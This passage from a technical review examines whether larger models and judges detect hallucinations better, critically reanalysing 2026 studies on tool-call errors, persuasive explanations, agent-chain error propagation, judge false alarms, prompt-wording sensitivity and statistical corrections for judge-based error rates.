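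*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) varied the generator and found the larger model's errors harder to detect. Mean AUROC across six detection methods fell from 0.582 for the 1.5B Qwen2.5 to 0.503 for the 3B. But each model answered only 50 questions from each of three sets. On one set, all five errors came from a model outside the Qwen family, so neither Qwen model has an AUROC there. On TruthfulQA, 93% of the answers were wrong, leaving only three or four correct ones per model. With 46 wrong answers and 4 correct ones, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.14 for a single AUROC. Averaging several methods reduces that error only a little when they all use the same answers, so the drop of 0.079 could easily be chance.

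Part of the drop may also come from a correction to the scores. Three methods tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones, so Cherif reversed their scores for all the models. One of them, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. For the 3B Qwen, it scored 0.307 on TruthfulQA and 0.385 on open-domain questions after the reversal, so it must have scored 0.693 and 0.615 before. Undoing the reversal for semantic entropy alone would raise the 3B model's average to about 0.55, but it would also change the 1.5B model's average.

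### Invented tool calls

An AI agent acts by sending tool calls, which are requests to other programs, for instance to transfer money. A call can have the right format but name the wrong function or give the wrong amount. *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for such errors on seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. One detector is a probe on activations at the function name, the arguments and the end of the call. Another treats the attention weights in each layer as a network of tokens and measures how well connected it is.

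They ran three Llama models twice, once in the main comparison and once in a separate experiment meant to isolate size:

| AUROC | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activation probe, main comparison** | 0.922 | 0.947 | 0.848 |
| **Activation probe, Llama-only experiment** | 0.886 | 0.919 | 0.916 |
| **Attention probe, main comparison** | 0.918 | 0.957 | 0.870 |
| **Attention probe, Llama-only experiment** | 0.570 | 0.665 | 0.839 |

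The 8B model's calls are the hardest to check in the main comparison, but not in the Llama-only experiment, where the attention probe improves steeply with size. Noël and colleagues conclude from the Llama-only result that attention-based detection benefits from scale, while activation probes are already near their limit at 1B. They attribute the lower attention scores in that experiment to using only eight layers per model. But the 1B model's score fell far more than the 8B's, even though eight layers are half of the 1B model's layers and only a quarter of the 8B's. The test sets were also small, with roughly 65 calls in the Llama-only experiment and 110 to 150 in the main one.

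It is also unclear whether the model generating the calls varied in size along with the model reading them. The paper describes the data and labels as identical for all seven models, which, taken literally, means that all seven read the same calls. But each model may have read calls it wrote itself. Either way, the two experiments disagree too much to support the claim that errors become steadily more detectable, or less detectable, as models grow.

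*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026), an earlier paper by the same first author, dealt with the base rate more carefully. It compared three models whose calls were wrong at nearly the same rate, between 20.0% and 21.7%, which makes precision comparable across them, though each comes from a different family. The paper describes the errors of Llama 3.1 8B as dramatically easier to detect, because one attention measure caught 213 of its 217 hallucinated calls. But that measure flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls, including 88% of the correct ones. Its precision was 23.6% and its AUROC was 0.541. Mistral 7B had the best overall detector, with an AUROC of 0.900.

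Matching the error rates matters because they don't always fall smoothly as models grow. In *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent*, Akash and Gupta counted how often Qwen3 models called a tool that did not exist. The rate was zero at 0.6B, 1.87% at 14B and zero at 32B. AUROC and AUC-PR can't be calculated for a model that makes no errors.

### Explanations that make errors harder to catch

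*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, April 2026) provides better evidence that stronger models' errors are harder to catch, because it kept the judges fixed and gave right and wrong answers equal weight. The study tested whether the explanation a model gives with its answer helps a reader notice that the answer is wrong. Three small commercial models judged each answer first without its explanation and later with it.

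The measure sorts the answers into four groups by whether the answer was correct and whether the judge initially accepted it. The researchers took the share of correct verdicts in each group after the judge had processed the explanation, then averaged the four shares. A judge that accepts everything scores 0.5 however accurate the generator is, so the measure avoids the base-rate problem in the knowledge-graph study.

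These are the results for MMLU, in order of the generator's accuracy:

| Generator | Accuracy | Wrong answers first accepted: share now rejected | Wrong answers first rejected: share still rejected | Average of all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo2-7B** | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| **Llama3.1-8B** | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| **Tulu3.1-8B** | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| **Qwen3** | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
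| **Grok-4** | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| **Llama4-Maverick** | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

With Grok-4, the judges reversed 80% of their correct rejections once they had the explanation. The judges could reason in writing before the first verdict but had to give the second directly, so some of the reversals may reflect less thinking rather than a persuasive explanation.

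The judges also accepted more correct answers. Of the correct answers they had first rejected, they now accepted 58% from Llama3.1-8B and 90% from Grok-4. The stronger models' explanations seem to have raised acceptance of correct and incorrect answers alike. A graded score might therefore show that the judges rank correct answers above incorrect ones better than the averages suggest.

The downward trend has clear exceptions, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as consistent across all five of their question sets. Llama4-Maverick answered 90% of the MATH500 competition problems correctly and still had the highest average of the seven, 0.83. Qwen3 had the highest average on TruthfulQA. On MATH500 it averaged only 0.52, but just 2% of its answers were wrong, so half of that average depends on very few cases. An accurate model's errors also tend to fall on harder questions, which small judges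 may be unable to check.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because further training had a similar effect on a model of fixed size. Tulu3.1-8B's accuracy on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K rose from 0.66 to 0.82 between two stages of its training, the second of which used preference optimisation (training a model towards answers that raters prefer). Meanwhile, the share of wrong answers that the judges first accepted and then rejected fell from 0.72 to 0.60.

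In a smaller test with 40 MATH500 problems, 19 students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the explanations and 80.9% with them. Rewriting the explanations in a clearer style gave no consistent improvement, but adding new information helped. For factual questions, the researchers had a stronger model check each claim and inserted its objections into the explanation, which raised the average by 0.03 to 0.09.

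### Errors that lead to more errors

Long answers add another complication, because one false claim can lead a model to make more. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) measured the share of false claims at the beginning of an answer and its relative rise by the end. The table below shows the results for three Qwen3 models on open-ended factual questions, with the last column calculated from the other two.

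| | False at the start | Relative rise | False at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 0.6B** | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% |
| **Qwen3 32B** | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% |

The 32B model makes far fewer false claims than the 0.6B model at both the start and the end of an answer, although the title and the relative figures can give the impression that it is less reliable. Its rate of false claims rises more, by 17 percentage points compared with 9, but the 0.6B model starts at 63% and so has less room to get worse.

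False claims also clustered more as the models grew. At 8B, a claim was false 29% of the time after a true claim and about half the time after a false one. This clustering could help a detector, since one confirmed error would be a good reason to check the next claim.

Chakrabarti argues that detectors that use the model's own uncertainty miss the later errors. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in the run. But these are average scores on false claims only. If semantic entropy also falls for true claims later in an answer, a detector could separate true claims from false ones as well as before. False alarms and AUROC can't be measured without true claims, and Chakrabarti does not claim to have compared detectors.

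### Models that guess and models that decline

The errors left for a detector also depend on whether a model guesses or declines when it lacks the answer. A wrong guess can still be detectable, since the model might give it a low P(True) when asked, or another detector might catch it.

How often a model guesses changes the detector's task. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 400, the first guesses wrongly 60% of the time and declines the rest, which gives 240 wrong answers. The second guesses wrongly only 5% of the time and declines the rest, which gives 20. Wrong answers then make up 29% of the first model's answers and 3% of the second's, and a detector with no skill would have an AUC-PR equal to that share in each case. If the second model declines whenever its uncertainty is high, most of its 20 errors are answers with low uncertainty, and a detector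 that relies on uncertainty would probably miss them.

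## Larger judges: errors caught and steadiness of verdicts

The seven reader models behind the plateau result have at most 9 billion parameters, and few of the other detectors discussed so far have more than about 70 billion. In 2026, several teams tested much larger judges. Most measured how many errors a judge catches, and one measured whether rewording the prompt changes its verdict.

### Planted errors in financial reports

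*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studcies how a false figure passes through a chain of four AI agents. The first agent extracts figures from a company's filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a report, and the fourth checks the report for consistency. Each later agent receives only the previous agent's text. In the paper's example, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second derives an 8.3% increase from the false figure, the third attributes the increase to supply chain problems, and the fourth approves the report.

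The agents worked on 140 questions about real filings. For each question, a program altered two or three figures in the first agent's output, for a total of 346 errors. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Five judges were asked to flag suspicious claims in the altered output. They didn't have the filings, so they could only judge a figure by whether it seemed plausible or matched what they already knew.

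| Judge | Errors caught | 95% interval | Dollar amounts caught | Percentages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 70B** | 51.4% | 46.2–56.6% | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| **GPT-4o** | 72.0% | 67.1–76.6% | – | – |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 72.5% | 67.6–77.2% | 69.6% | 98.0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 75.7% | 71.1–80.3% | 71.1% | 95.9% |
| **Qwen3.5-397B** | 87.0% | 83.2–90.5% | 85.6% | 98.0% |

Qwen's lead over DeepSeek is too large to be due to chance. Qwen caught 59 errors that DeepSeek missed, and DeepSeek caught 20 that Qwen missed. Singh and Pawar call the limit on detection "structural" because no judge came close to 100% without the filings. But that limit is above Qwen's 87%, because Qwen and DeepSeek together caught 93% of the errors.

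These figures are sensitivities, meaning the share of errors each judge caught. The study didn't count the judges' false alarms, so a judge that flagged every number would have scored 100%. The only false-alarm figure in the paper, one in 266 interventions, is for a separate rule-based check that compared the agents' numbers with reference values.

The ranking can't isolate the effect of size either. The five judges come from five developers, and OpenAI and Google haven't published the sizes of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-V3.2 has about 670 billion parameters but ranked below Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 17 billion parameters per token, about a quarter as many as Llama 3 70B. The detection rates also follow the order of release, from Llama 3 in April 2024 to Qwen3.5 in February 2026, so newer training could explain the ranking just as well as size could.

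The judge's place in the chain of agents mattered about as much as the choice of judge. GPT-4o caught 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output but 50.9% in the last agent's. Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to detect as agents rework them, but some of the false figures had probably dropped out of the text before the last stage. In another run, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agents and no checking, only 60.7% of the planted errors survived to the final report. Singh and Pawar projected from GPT-4o's decline that Qwen3.5-397B would catch 60% to 65% of errors at the last stage, but they did not measure this.

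### False alarms and the GPT-6 judges

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, counted both misses and false alarms. Their test, from October 2026, includes two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models. They compared six judges on 9,852 items. Five were decision models, which return one of a fixed set of labels with a probability for each instead of writing a reply. The sixth, GPT-6 Sol, is an ordinary language model that they prompted for a verdict. These are the results for four of the judges on RAGTruth's test responses:

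| Judge | Parameters | Hallucinations caught | Clean responses flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Sol** | not published | 94% | 29% | 82.7% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | not published | 98% | 70% | 64.0% |
| **Perplexity's decision model** | 27B | 69% | 3% | 82.7% |
| **Cloudflare's decision model** | 27B | 40% | 3% | 68.2% |

Luna caught the most errors in the study by Liu and colleagues, but it also flagged most of the clean responses. It would have ranked first if they had counted only the errors caught, as the agent-chain study did. Its confidence was little help in telling correct flags from false ones, since it was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95.

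The two 27-billion-parameter models differ by more than 14 points, so parameter count alone is a poor predictor of how well a model detects hallucinations. Perplexity's model ties with Sol in balanced accuracy at under 1% of the cost, but they make different errors. Perplexity's model caught 96% of responses with three or more marked hallucinations but only 57% of those with one, while Sol caught 91% of those with one.

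Sol's false-alarm rate may be lower than it appears. Sol flagged about 500 of the 1,732 responses that RAGTruth's annotators left unmarked. Yu and colleagues' relabelling suggests that more than a third of such responses contain a hallucination, so some of Sol's apparent false alarms could be errors the annotators missed. If so, Sol is better than its tie with Perplexity's model suggests.

Sol usually did better than the best decision model on the other types of error, leading by 2.7 points on statements that contradict known facts, 3.9 on texts that contradict themselves and 7.8 on violated instructions. Luna led by 0.7 points on invented facts, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

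The difference between Luna and Sol doesn't measure the effect of size. OpenAI hasn't published either model's size, and Luna ran as a decision model while Sol wrote out its verdict and its own estimate of the probabilities. This test can't show whether detection levels off among late-2026 models, because that would require comparing several known sizes within one family.

### Medical images: larger models reject more trick questions

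Experiments on images do include pairs of models of known size. In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, Cao and Peng (2026) gave ten vision-language models 1,000 questions about scans, heart traces and tissue samples. A quarter were ordinary. The rest were trick questions, which either didn't fit the type of image, assumed something false, or openly suggested a false answer. These required the models to detect that something in the question was wrong, though not to judge another model's text.

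| Accuracy (%), smaller to larger model | Overall | Ordinary | Wrong type of image | False assumption | False suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-1.5, 7B to 13B** | 40.3 to 43.9 | 42.8 to 46.8 | 48.8 to 56.4 | 52.0 to 54.0 | 17.6 to 18.4 |
| **Qwen2-VL, 2B to 7B** | 21.7 to 40.0 | 51.2 to 55.6 | 24.0 to 80.8 | 10.8 to 20.0 | 0.8 to 3.6 |
| **Qwen3-VL, 4B to 8B** | 64.2 to 72.9 | 64.8 to 62.8 | 97.6 to 98.8 | 74.8 to 92.0 | 19.6 to 38.0 |
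| **MedGemma, 4B to 27B** | 27.0 to 57.1 | 51.2 to 51.2 | 52.4 to 86.0 | 2.4 to 70.0 | 2.0 to 21.2 |

Overall accuracy rose with size in all four families, although LLaVA's gain of 3.6 points is less than two standard errors. Most of the improvement came from questions containing a false assumption. MedGemma's accuracy on these rose from 2.4% to 70.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions was the same at both sizes. The larger models were apparently better at rejecting false assumptions, but not much better at reading the images. They weren't simply objecting to every question, because their accuracy on ordinary questions would then have fallen sharply.

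Model family also mattered. MedGemma 27B, which has extra medical training, scored 57.1%, below the 64.2% of Qwen3-VL 4B. Cao and Peng report no significant difference between the two, but their test is weak for this purpose. It ranks the ten models on each of 20 combinations of question and image type, and two models' average ranks must differ by about three places to count as significant. The accuracy gap of 7.1 points on 1,000 questions is about three standard errors, so it is probably real.

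### From 9 to 122 billion parameters

*SVGFaith* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two judges from the Qwen3.5 family, with 9 billion and 122 billion parameters. The judges rated drawings that other models had made from written descriptions, so an error might be a missing object or the wrong colour. The drawings are in SVG, a format that stores an image as shapes instead of pixels.

In the main test, human annotators picked the more faithful drawing in each of 1,327 pairs. Each judge rated every drawing separately from 1 to 5. A judge was correct on a pair only if it gave the higher rating to the drawing the annotators preferred, so ties counted as failures. The larger judge was correct on 75.4% of the pairs and the smaller one on 65.5%.

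The researchers also gave the 9B judge a ten-point scale. In a separate test, they asked the 9B model whether the drawing matched the description and used its probability of "Yes" as the score, much like P(True).

| Judge and method | Right | Tied | Reversed | Right when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **9B, five-point scale** | 65.5% | 27.1% | 7.4% | 89.8% |
| **9B, ten-point scale** | 70.7% | 22.7% | 6.6% | 91.5% |
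| **122B, five-point scale** | 75.4% | 17.9% | 6.7% | 91.8% |
| **9B, probability of "Yes"** | 85.0% | 5.2% | 9.8% | 89.7% |

Most of the larger judge's advantage comes from fewer ties. On pairs where neither judge gave a tie, the two picked the right drawing about equally often. Giving half credit for ties, as AUROC does, shrinks the gap from 9.9 points to 5.3. The ten-point scale alone improved the 9B judge about half as much as switching to the larger model did, and using the probability of "Yes" as the score took it well past the 122B judge. Liang and colleagues don't report a probability-based score for the 122B model, which might still have done better than the 9B judge with the same method.

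The pattern was clearer on 1,842 pairs with a planted error. Half of these pairs compare two drawings with one description, and the 122B judge got 90.2% of them right, compared with 77.1% for the 9B judge. The other half compare two descriptions with one drawing, and the 122B judge got 85.7% right, compared with 74.8% for the 9B judge. Both judges reversed fewer than 2% of the pairs in either half, so the entire gain came from fewer ties. The gain still matters to anyone using whole-number ratings, because a tie on such a pair means the judge missed the planted error.

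The smaller judge in this comparison has 9 billion parameters, as many as the largest of the seven reader models, and the larger judge was clearly better. Lee and colleagues' probes also improved between 8 and 70 billion parameters on TruthfulQA. The narrow range of scores among models below 10 billion parameters therefore doesn't establish how larger models perform. But the 122B judge is a mixture of experts that uses only about 10 billion parameters per token, so the two Qwen3.5 judges differ in design as well as size.

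### When a prompt reverses the ranking

How the prompt defines a hallucination can change which judge looks best. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had seven judges check 900 short answers against reference answers. A human annotator had labelled each answer as hallucinated only if it contradicted the reference or contained a false specific claim.

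With one prompt, the judges had to flag anything the reference didn't support, which includes true details that it leaves out. With another, they used the annotator's definition. These are the shares of verdicts that matched the human labels, calculated from the published error counts:

| Judge | Flag anything unsupported | Flag only what is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | 64.0% | 68.2% |
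| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 63.8% | 75.9% |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 73.1% | 79.2% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 75.3% | 82.8% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 70.0% | 86.2% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 57.2% | 86.3% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 85.9% | 87.6% |

OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its three models, but nano and mini are small versions of GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 is a later and more capable model. With the first prompt, accuracy falls from nano to mini to GPT-5.4, while with the second it rises from nano to mini and then levels off. A researcher who tried only one prompt could have reported that more capable judges do worse or that they plateau, depending on which prompt it was.

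GPT-5.4 probably scored so low with the first prompt because it followed the instruction strictly. It missed only 4 of the 401 hallucinated answers but flagged 381 of the 499 correct ones. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 84 correct answers with the same prompt, so capability doesn't determine how literally a judge applies a definition.

The plateau under the second prompt may be partly due to the labels. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers, and agreement between the two annotators was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For this mix of answers, that is the same label about 90% of the time. A judge that already matches one annotator on 86% to 88% of the answers has little room to show improvement.

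### Does a verdict survive rewording?

Valjakka and colleagues changed what the judge had to decide, whereas *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) changed only the wording of the prompt. For example, the judge had to answer yes or no to whether a statement was "factually correct" in one prompt and "accurate" in another.

The current version of JudgeSense replaces one from April 2026, which the team withdrew after review. The old version always put the correct candidate first, so a judge that always picked the first option looked perfect. The new version tests 25 judges on 880 items in four tasks: deciding whether a statement from TruthfulQA is true, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the response that people preferred. The first task is closest to hallucination detection.

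The Judge Sensitivity Score, or JSS, is the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict under both wordings. A score of 0.8 means that rewording changed one verdict in five. The score does not measure whether the verdicts are correct, so a judge that gives the same wrong verdict under both wordings of every item scores 1.0.

A judge can also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same, because of randomness in how the model runs. The researchers therefore sent every prompt twice and subtracted the agreement between identical prompts from the agreement between reworded ones:

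$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{reworded}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{repeated}}$$

A value of −0.05 means that rewording changed about five more verdicts per hundred than repeating the prompt did. The researchers treat values smaller than 0.02 in size as too small to matter in practice. The average across judges was −0.057 for true-or-false statements and −0.181 for coherence. Reducing the five coherence ratings to "high" and "low" removed 59% of the coherence effect, so a yes-or-no verdict is steadier partly because there are fewer ratings to switch between.

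This correction has a weakness, which the researchers point out. Suppose a judge answers "yes" to an item with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other. Its expected agreement is

$$\text{reworded: } pq+(1-p)(1-q), \qquad \text{repeated: } \tfrac12\left[p^2+(1-p)^2+q^2+(1-q)^2\right]$$

and the difference simplifies to $-(p-q)^2$. A judge that answers "yes" with probability 0.7 under one wording and 0.5 under the other scores −0.04. So does a judge without any randomness that changes 4 verdicts in 100. The second judge agrees with itself across wordings 96% of the time, and the first only 50%. Randomness can therefore make an unreliable judge look insensitive to wording. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret ΔJSS when agreement between identical prompts is below 0.90.

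They used three Qwen3 models to look for an effect of size. Each cell gives the values for 8B, 14B and 32B, in that order, and a dash marks a ΔJSS that they don't interpret:

| Task | JSS, reworded | JSS, repeated | ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True or false** | 0.852, 0.888, 0.952 | 0.912, 0.930, 0.996 | −0.060, −0.042, −0.044 |
| **Coherence** | 0.560, 0.576, 0.704 | 0.728, 0.780, 0.976 | –, –, −0.272 |
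| **Relevance** | 0.870, 0.932, 0.952 | 0.908, 0.960, 0.992 | −0.032, −0.004, −0.036 |
| **Preference** | 0.769, 0.869, 0.954 | 0.827, 0.912, 0.996 | –, −0.050, −0.027 |

(For relevance and preference, ΔJSS uses only one order of the two candidates, so it doesn't equal the difference between the other columns.)

A fourfold increase in parameters brings no consistent gain in ΔJSS. On relevance, the 14B model is the steadiest, and the 32B model is no better than the 8B. Bellibatlu and colleagues caution that all three missing values belong to the smaller models, and that they tested no Qwen3 model below 8B. They also planned to compare OpenAI's gpt-oss models at 20 and 120 billion parameters, but the provider's free service was too slow. They claim only that size didn't predict stability within the Qwen3 family.

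In the uncorrected scores, however, larger Qwen3 models were more likely to keep their verdicts after a rewording on all four tasks. On the true-or-false statements, the 8B model changed its verdict on 37 of 250 and the 32B model on 12. Someone who runs each prompt once would notice this improvement, whether the changes come from wording or from randomness. Some of the 8B model's changes on relevance and preference are unusable replies, a problem that also lowered the larger Mixtral's scores on HalluciGen. But on the true-or-false task, fewer than 1% of the 8B model's replies were unusable.

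It isn't clear that size caused the improvement. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same true-or-false verdict 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical, so small models aren't always this erratic. The Qwen3 models' settings or hosting may have contributed. The Llama results also suggest that ΔJSS itself can improve. It was closer to zero for Llama 3.3 70B than for Llama 3.1 8B on all four tasks (−0.048 versus −0.114 on true-or-false statements), though the two models belong to different releases.

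Accuracy can therefore rise with model size even when verdicts don't become steadier under rewording, at least by the corrected measure. Anyone choosing a larger judge needs to test both, because JSS doesn't measure whether verdicts are right, and accuracy under a single prompt doesn't show how many verdicts would change with another wording.

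## What a larger detector can and cannot fix in an evaluation

An evaluator usually runs a hallucination detector to estimate what share of a model's outputs are hallucinated, or to find out which of several models hallucinates least. A detector that catches more hallucinations does not necessarily do either better. When hallucinations are rare, false alarms have a larger effect on the estimated share, and a ranking can be wrong if the detector makes more mistakes on one model's outputs than on another's.

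### How false alarms inflate a low rate

Recall that a judge with sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$ flags a share

$$r = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

of outputs when the true hallucination rate is $\pi$. An evaluator who simply counts flags reports $r$ instead. Suppose 5% of outputs are hallucinated, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90. It correctly flags 3.75% of all outputs and wrongly flags 9.5%, so the reported rate is 13.3%. The table shows what happens when one of the judge's two error rates improves, and repeats the calculation for a model that hallucinates far more often.

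| Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate, true rate 5% | Reported rate, true rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 13.3% | 36.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 14.0% | 42.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.98 | 5.7% | 31.2% |

At a true rate of 5%, the more sensitive judge gives a slightly worse estimate, while the more specific one comes close to the truth. The error in the reported rate is

$$r-\pi = f(1-\pi) - (1-s)\pi$$

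or false alarms minus misses. Catching more hallucinations removes misses that had been cancelling out some of the false alarms. At a true rate of 40%, there are more misses than false alarms, so improving specificity alone makes the estimate worse.

In the October 2026 comparison of decision models, GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's 27-billion-parameter model tied in balanced accuracy on RAGTruth. If their error rates stayed the same on outputs with a true hallucination rate of 5%, Sol would flag 32% of the outputs and Perplexity's model about 6%. Cloudflare's model, which missed 60% of the hallucinations in the comparison, would flag about 5%. That total would be accurate only because its false alarms would offset its misses.

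### The correction and the labels it needs

If $s$ and $f$ are known, the evaluator can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

For the first judge, $(0.1325-0.10)/(0.75-0.10)$ recovers the true rate of 5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. The denominator is Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction works only if the judge does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, and it becomes unstable as $J$ approaches zero.

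People have to label some outputs to estimate $s$ and $f$. With $M$ verdicts from the judge, and separate sets of $n_H$ hallucinated and $n_C$ correct outputs labelled by people, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{M}+\frac{\pi^2 s(1-s)}{n_H}+\frac{(1-\pi)^2 f(1-f)}{n_C}}$$

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the term with $M$. For the judge with $s=0.75$ and $f=0.10$, 10,000 verdicts and 100 human labels of each kind give a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, almost as large as the rate being estimated. Increasing the verdicts to a million would leave the error at 4.4 points, but labelling 1,000 correct outputs instead of 100 would reduce it to 1.5.

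If the labelled outputs come from the model being evaluated, correcting the judge's verdicts can give a less precise estimate of the hallucination rate than ignoring the judge. A random sample of 2,000 outputs contains about 100 hallucinated and 1,900 correct ones. Using those labels to correct the judge's verdicts on 10,000 other outputs gives an estimate with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, while counting the hallucinations in the 2,000 labelled outputs gives one with a standard error of 0.5 points.

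A newer method, PPI++, avoids this by starting from the human count $h$ and using the judge only to adjust it:

$$\hat\pi = h + \lambda\,(r_{\text{all}} - r_{\text{labelled}})$$

The two rates in brackets are the shares the judge flags among all outputs and among the labelled ones, and $\lambda$ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge flags unusually few outputs in the labelled sample, for example, that sample probably contains unusually few hallucinations, so the method raises the estimate. With unlimited verdicts, the share of human labels this saves, compared with counting alone, is the squared correlation between verdict and truth:

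$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi)(s-f)^2}{r(1-r)}$$

At a true rate of 5%, the first judge in the table saves 17% of the labels, the more sensitive one 25%, and the more specific one 47%. A better judge therefore saves more labels, but how many more depends on which errors it makes less often.

Evaluators often use the Rogan–Gladen formula because they can measure $s$ and $f$ once and reuse them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper raise similar points. GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 pairs of comments labelled by people, and the researchers applied these values to 65,704 pairs. The specificity comes from 3 errors in 94 pairs, so the false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 1% to 9%. In none of the labelled pairs were both reviewers human, and the researchers call the assumption that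 the same rates apply to such pairs "plausible but untested".

### When error rates differ between the models being ranked

If a judge has the same error rates for every generator, it shrinks the measured gaps between generators but still ranks them correctly on average. Unequal error rates can reverse the order. Suppose one generator hallucinates in 5% of outputs and another in 8%. The judge catches 75% of hallucinations from both, but wrongly flags 10% of the first generator's correct outputs and 4% of the second's. The reported hallucination rates are then 13.3% and 9.7%, so the worse generator looks better.

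Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judges had to decide whether answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B were correct. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. These are the estimates from one judge, Mistral Large:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
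|---|---|---|
| **Counting verdicts** | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| **Correction, one set of error rates for both models** | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| **Correction, separate error rates** | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| **PPI++, separate labels** | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

When the correction uses the same error rates for both models, it divides the raw gap by $J$. This can't change the sign, so the correction kept the wrong ranking and widened the gap. The published figures fit a $J$ of 0.38, the value for Qwen's answers, but the judge's $J$ on Gemma's answers was 0.09. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the gap.

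The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a higher $J$ on both models' answers but did not solve this. Its two values differed slightly more (0.35 compared with 0.29), and using shared error rates still reversed the ranking. Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each model before trusting a comparison. JudgeSense found that rewording a prompt changes some verdicts, so these estimates apply only to one judge with one prompt. Mistakes in the human labels also distort the estimates.

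### Where a stronger model is the direct remedy

These corrections can fix a total, but they can't identify which outputs are false. If a judge accepts a wrong proof because it can't check the algebra, or a wrong date because it lacks the relevant knowledge, the direct remedy is a judge with that ability or knowledge.

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested how much this ability depends on model size, using general judging tasks rather than hallucination detection. In JudgeBench, the judge picks which of two answers is correct; in LLMBar, which of two follows an instruction; and in RewardBench 2, which of four is best. Three of the judges are Kev models, open decision models of different sizes trained from the Qwen3.5 family. The table gives their accuracy when they choose between the answers directly and when they assess each answer separately against a checklist of yes-or-no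 questions.

| | Guessing | Kev 0.8B | Kev 4B | Kev 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **JudgeBench, direct choice** | 50% | 54.0% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| **JudgeBench, checklist** | 50% | 60.6% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| **LLMBar, direct choice** | 50% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| **LLMBar, checklist** | 50% | 60.1% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| **RewardBench 2, direct choice** | 25% | 32.7% | 57.3% | 58.0% |
| **RewardBench 2, checklist** | 25% | 32.3% | 71.0% | 73.0% |
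| **JudgeBench verdicts reversed when the answers swap places** | 50% | 68.0% | 38.6% | 38.3% |

The smallest model is near chance when it chooses directly. It reverses more verdicts than coin flips would, so it often picks a position rather than an answer. From 4B to 9B, accuracy rises by at most 3 points and the share of reversals hardly changes. Model size increases fivefold from 0.8B to 4B and only slightly more than doubles from 4B to 9B, but even per doubling, JudgeBench gains fall from about 5 points to 2. With 350 pairs, a gain of 2.5 points could easily be chance. These results fit a plateau within the family, at scores well below the 94.7% that Claude Opus 5.5 reached on JudgeBench using reasoning.

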